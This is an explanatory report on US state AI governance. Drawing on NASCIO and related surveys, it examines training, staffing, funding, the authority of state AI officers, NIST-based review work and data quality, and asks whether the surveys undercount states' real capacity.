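Under an AI policy, staff have to review proposed uses, keep the inventory current and check that vendors do what their contracts require. In 2025, 71 percent of responding CIOs (36 of 51) told NASCIO that their state trained employees on generative AI, but only 25 percent (13) reported dedicated funding for the technology. Twenty-seven percent (14) had measures in place on its impact on operations and the workforce. Since 46 respondents reported pilots, at least 33 states and territories were running them without dedicated funding.

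### Training

A CIO could report employee training whether the state offered an optional one-hour video or required a course with a final test. NASCIO did not publish how many employees had finished a course or what the courses taught.

A state could truthfully tell NASCIO that it trains its employees in AI if it copied any of the following programs, which differ a great deal. New York expanded its AI training resources in April 2026 to its whole workforce of more than 100,000, after a pilot with eight agencies, according to StateScoop. The article does not say whether the training is required, so the number of employees who take it may be far smaller. Washington, D.C., made training mandatory for all employees and contractors in February. Its free program covers the basics of writing prompts, responsible innovation and how to recognize deepfakes. San José, California, has taught more than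 1,000 city employees since 2024 to develop AI tools for their own departments, including one that checks contractors' submissions for missing information.

Most of this training is for people who use AI, but governing AI takes other skills. For example, a lesson on writing prompts doesn't prepare a procurement officer to judge a vendor's claims about accuracy.

Still, 71 percent is high for training on a technology that most state employees had first met less than three years earlier. When NASCIO asked in 2023, 98 percent of respondents had training on cybersecurity awareness, a much older subject. The weakness is that at least nine respondents reported guardrails for generative AI but no training, so employees in those governments may be working under rules that nobody has explained to them.

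### Staff

State CIOs were short of technical staff before generative AI added to their work. In 2023, nearly 80 percent told NASCIO they lacked the workforce to meet current and future demand for cloud services. Most said contractors made up about a fifth of their staff, and 49 percent expected to add state IT employees over the next three years. One CIO warned that much of the workforce in most state organizations was at or within a year or two of retirement age.

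In the 2024 survey, NASCIO asked state CIOs what had helped most with recruiting and retention, apart from higher pay. Reskilling current employees was the most common answer, at 68 percent, followed by remote work and dropping the requirement for a four-year degree, at 64 percent each. For the year ahead, 92 percent made recruiting and keeping qualified staff a priority and 77 percent prioritized reskilling, but only 38 percent planned to prioritize higher pay. States that compete for AI specialists with these priorities will probably fill many AI jobs with people they already employ.

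Thirty-four percent of CIOs also prioritized using generative AI for workforce tasks. A year earlier, NASCIO had argued that states could only overcome their workforce problems through reforms and more automation. That may well work, but someone also has to review and monitor each new tool.

NASCIO wrote in 2024 that a skills gap, poor data quality and a lack of AI governance were still holding back AI in the states. It cited a 2021 report for this, so this is weaker evidence than the survey's own answers. The closest question in the 2024 survey was about obstacles to digital services in general, and CIOs put funding first, data quality second and workforce skills third.

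In 2024, only 36 percent of CIOs planned to assess their technology workforce's skills and retirement dates in the coming year, which may help explain the low figure for workforce impact. A state that doesn't know what its staff can do now will find it hard to tell how AI is changing their jobs.

StateScoop gives no staffing, training or funding figures from the 2026 State CIO Survey.

### Money

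The way states pay for central technology makes AI governance awkward to fund. Most CIO organizations bill other agencies for services, and in 2023 eight got all their revenue that way. An agency will pay for the email accounts it uses, but no single agency orders a statewide AI review board, so the CIO has to spread the board's cost over the rates for other services. Overhead in those rates was already the agencies' most common complaint, according to NASCIO. Many CIOs therefore wanted a mix of billing and general tax revenue. One argued that general funds for innovation and research would make the technology office "much more proactive."

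In 2025, 48 percent of CIOs told NASCIO that they had received supplemental funds for modernization, and 38 percent had received them for innovation. Half said their organization's budget had gone up for fiscal year 2026, while 18 percent reported a cut. A CIO could pay for AI work from any of these sources and still report no dedicated funding for generative AI. NASCIO does not report how much of the money went to AI.

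Supplemental funds may not last, however. About a quarter of CIOs described theirs as one-time special funding, which can pay for a pilot but not for ongoing costs such as a reviewer's salary. A few states told NASCIO that they had funded data governance planning at first but not in later budgets, so new work slowed or stopped. Many CIOs also expected federal cuts to affect them eventually, and those who bill agencies for services would be affected as those agencies' budgets shrank.

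### The 2026 State AI Officer Survey

NASCIO published its separate survey of state AI officers, which covers 33 states and territories, on November 17, 2026. StateScoop reports these results:

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| First person to hold the role as currently defined | 76% |
| Jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies | 72% |
| Can set enterprise AI policies and standards alone | 44% |
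| Share that power with another entity | 16% |
| Can enforce compliance with the policies | just over half |
| State has AI policies or guidance | 97% |
| State has a process for reviewing proposed AI uses | 83% |
| State uses the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | about 75% |
| State has no dedicated AI budget | 56% |
| Insufficient staffing is among the biggest challenges | 75% |

NASCIO found that at least 46 states had someone directing AI in 2026, and 25 had a person with AI in their title. In 2023, fewer than 20 percent of states, or fewer than ten, had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. The 25 is the fairer comparison with that earlier figure because both are counts of titles.

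These posts differ greatly in power. Illinois created its chief AI officer role in 2025 as the state's principal executive and policy authority for AI and machine learning, according to GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026). Maryland appointed a senior adviser for responsible AI, who works across sectors to support the technology's responsible use, according to GovTech's *Maryland’s New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026). A count of people with AI in their title would presumably include both. Oklahoma chose a serving official, Tai Phan, then chief technology officer of the state's Office of Management and Enterprise Services, as its chief AI and technology officer, according to Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers* (2025).

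#### Authority

The percentages on authority are consistent with 32 officers having answered. If so, 23 had jurisdiction over every executive agency, 14 could set policy alone, five shared that power and 13 had no formal power to set policy. At least nine were therefore responsible for AI across the whole executive branch but could not set its AI policy alone.

This may matter less than it seems, because state CIOs created most of the posts by directive, and an officer who can't block a purchase may be able to ask the CIO to do it. But that depends on who the CIO is, and in 2025 the median CIO had been in the job for only about two years. A new CIO can withdraw a predecessor's directive much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

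State chief data officers, an older role, have a firmer legal basis than AI officers. In the Beeck Center's *2025 State CDO Survey* (2025), 44 percent of the 27 respondents said a statute established their role, and only 19 percent named a CIO directive. Even so, about a quarter said nothing had officially established it, and two-thirds reported to the CIO or to someone in the CIO's organization. Statutes may eventually establish AI officers' roles too, but the data officers' experience suggests that many AI officers will still work under the CIO.

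NASCIO recommends that chief AI officers have "full authority to establish and enforce enterprise AI standards." It argues that this would reduce the burden on agencies and staff and increase cooperation. The survey did not test that claim, and an agency that knows its own programs well might reasonably prefer to share that authority.

#### Review work and the NIST framework

The NIST framework is voluntary and divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" means setting roles and policies, "map" means identifying where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing its risks, and "manage" means deciding how to respond to them. A state can do most of the first by assigning roles and writing policies. The other three take staff time for every system, so a state with 200 AI uses in its inventory would have to repeat much of the work 200 times.

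Twenty-four of 32 officers put staffing among their biggest challenges, probably because most of the group had a review process to run. StateScoop gives no figures on how many proposed uses the states had reviewed or turned down, or how long a review took.

The budget answers are close to those CIOs gave the year before. In 2026, 56 percent of the 32 governments that answered had no dedicated AI budget, so at most 14 had one. In 2025, 13 CIOs reported dedicated funding for generative AI. The share looks much higher in 2026 mostly because fewer governments answered.

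#### Who answered

The officers were describing their own jobs, which they know better than anyone. But those who want more staff have reason to stress the shortage, and those who wrote their state's policy have reason to rate it well. Three-quarters are the first to hold the role as currently defined, so they have no predecessor whose account could be compared with theirs.

At least 13 of the 46 states with someone directing AI did not take part in the survey. States where nobody actively does the job were probably the least likely to respond, so the results on policies and review processes are probably too favorable for the country as a whole. Shortages of money and staff could be worse in the states that did not respond, although a state that uses little AI needs fewer people to govern its use.

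### Data readiness

Many AI tools draw on records agencies already hold, and those records are often in poor order. In 2025, 66 percent of CIOs told NASCIO that their state's data governance was in its beginning stages, about the same as the 69 percent in 2023. In 2023, only 16 percent of CIOs said their state had a formal program to teach employees to understand and use data.

In 2024, NASCIO and EY surveyed CIOs and chief data officers from 46 states. Of those who responded, 95 percent expected the spread of AI to affect the importance of data management, according to NASCIO and EY's *Is Your State Data Quality Ready for GenAI?* Only 22 percent had a dedicated data quality program, GovTech's *NASCIO Survey Exposes the Hard Data Truths of AI Adoption* reports. Many states concentrated on analyzing data and neglected its upkeep, such as recording what each field means or making a named person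 responsible for a dataset.

The Consulting Report's *State CIOs Face Data Quality Challenges Amid Growing AI Adoption, Survey Finds* adds that 72 percent managed data quality reactively, fixing errors after someone had found them. Eighty-three percent had little or no funding for data quality, and 41 percent had a dedicated data management officer. EY (2024) says the report recommended data literacy training and formal governance policies. EY has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells consulting services to governments, but the CIOs' answers to NASCIO's own survey also suggest that data quality is a problem.

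Poor data limits some uses of AI more than others. An employee can draft a memo with a chatbot even if the state's databases are unreliable, but a tool that answers questions about a person's benefits needs accurate records. This may be another reason states have used generative AI mainly for office work.

### Missing capacity, or capacity the surveys don't count?

Judging by these figures, states wrote rules faster than they found the people and money to apply them. Code for America reached a similar view in its 2026 assessment. It found broad progress in readiness (leadership, capacity and infrastructure) and rapid growth in piloting, but scaling beyond pilots was limited and impact at scale was rare.

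The surveys cover dedicated AI money and staff, which leaves out the officials with other titles who do much of the work. Digital Government Hub's *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance* (2025) notes that states may add the chief AI officer's duties to an existing post. Chief procurement officers oversee how the state buys AI, and financial officers handle budgeting and cost-benefit analysis. NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) reports that 31 states have a chief privacy officer or equivalent, many of them central to AI governance. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, in a survey covering all 50 states and two territories, 94 percent of security chiefs helped write security policies for generative AI and 84 percent helped with strategy.

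The 25 percent with dedicated funding is a poor measure of how many states pay for AI work. A state can govern AI reasonably well from shared budgets, and a separate budget line could be very small.

Three-quarters of the AI officers named staffing as a major problem, even though they presumably know which colleagues help them, so shared staff do not explain the shortage they report. Those colleagues also have little time to spare. NASCIO's report on privacy officers has "limited resources" in its title, and the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (NASCIO and Deloitte, 2026) describes security chiefs who face worse threats and the spread of AI while budgets tighten. Only 26 percent of those chiefs were very or extremely confident that their state's information was safe from cyber threats, down from 48 percent in 2022. A security chief in that position can help write an AI policy once,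 but will struggle to review every new tool an agency wants to buy.
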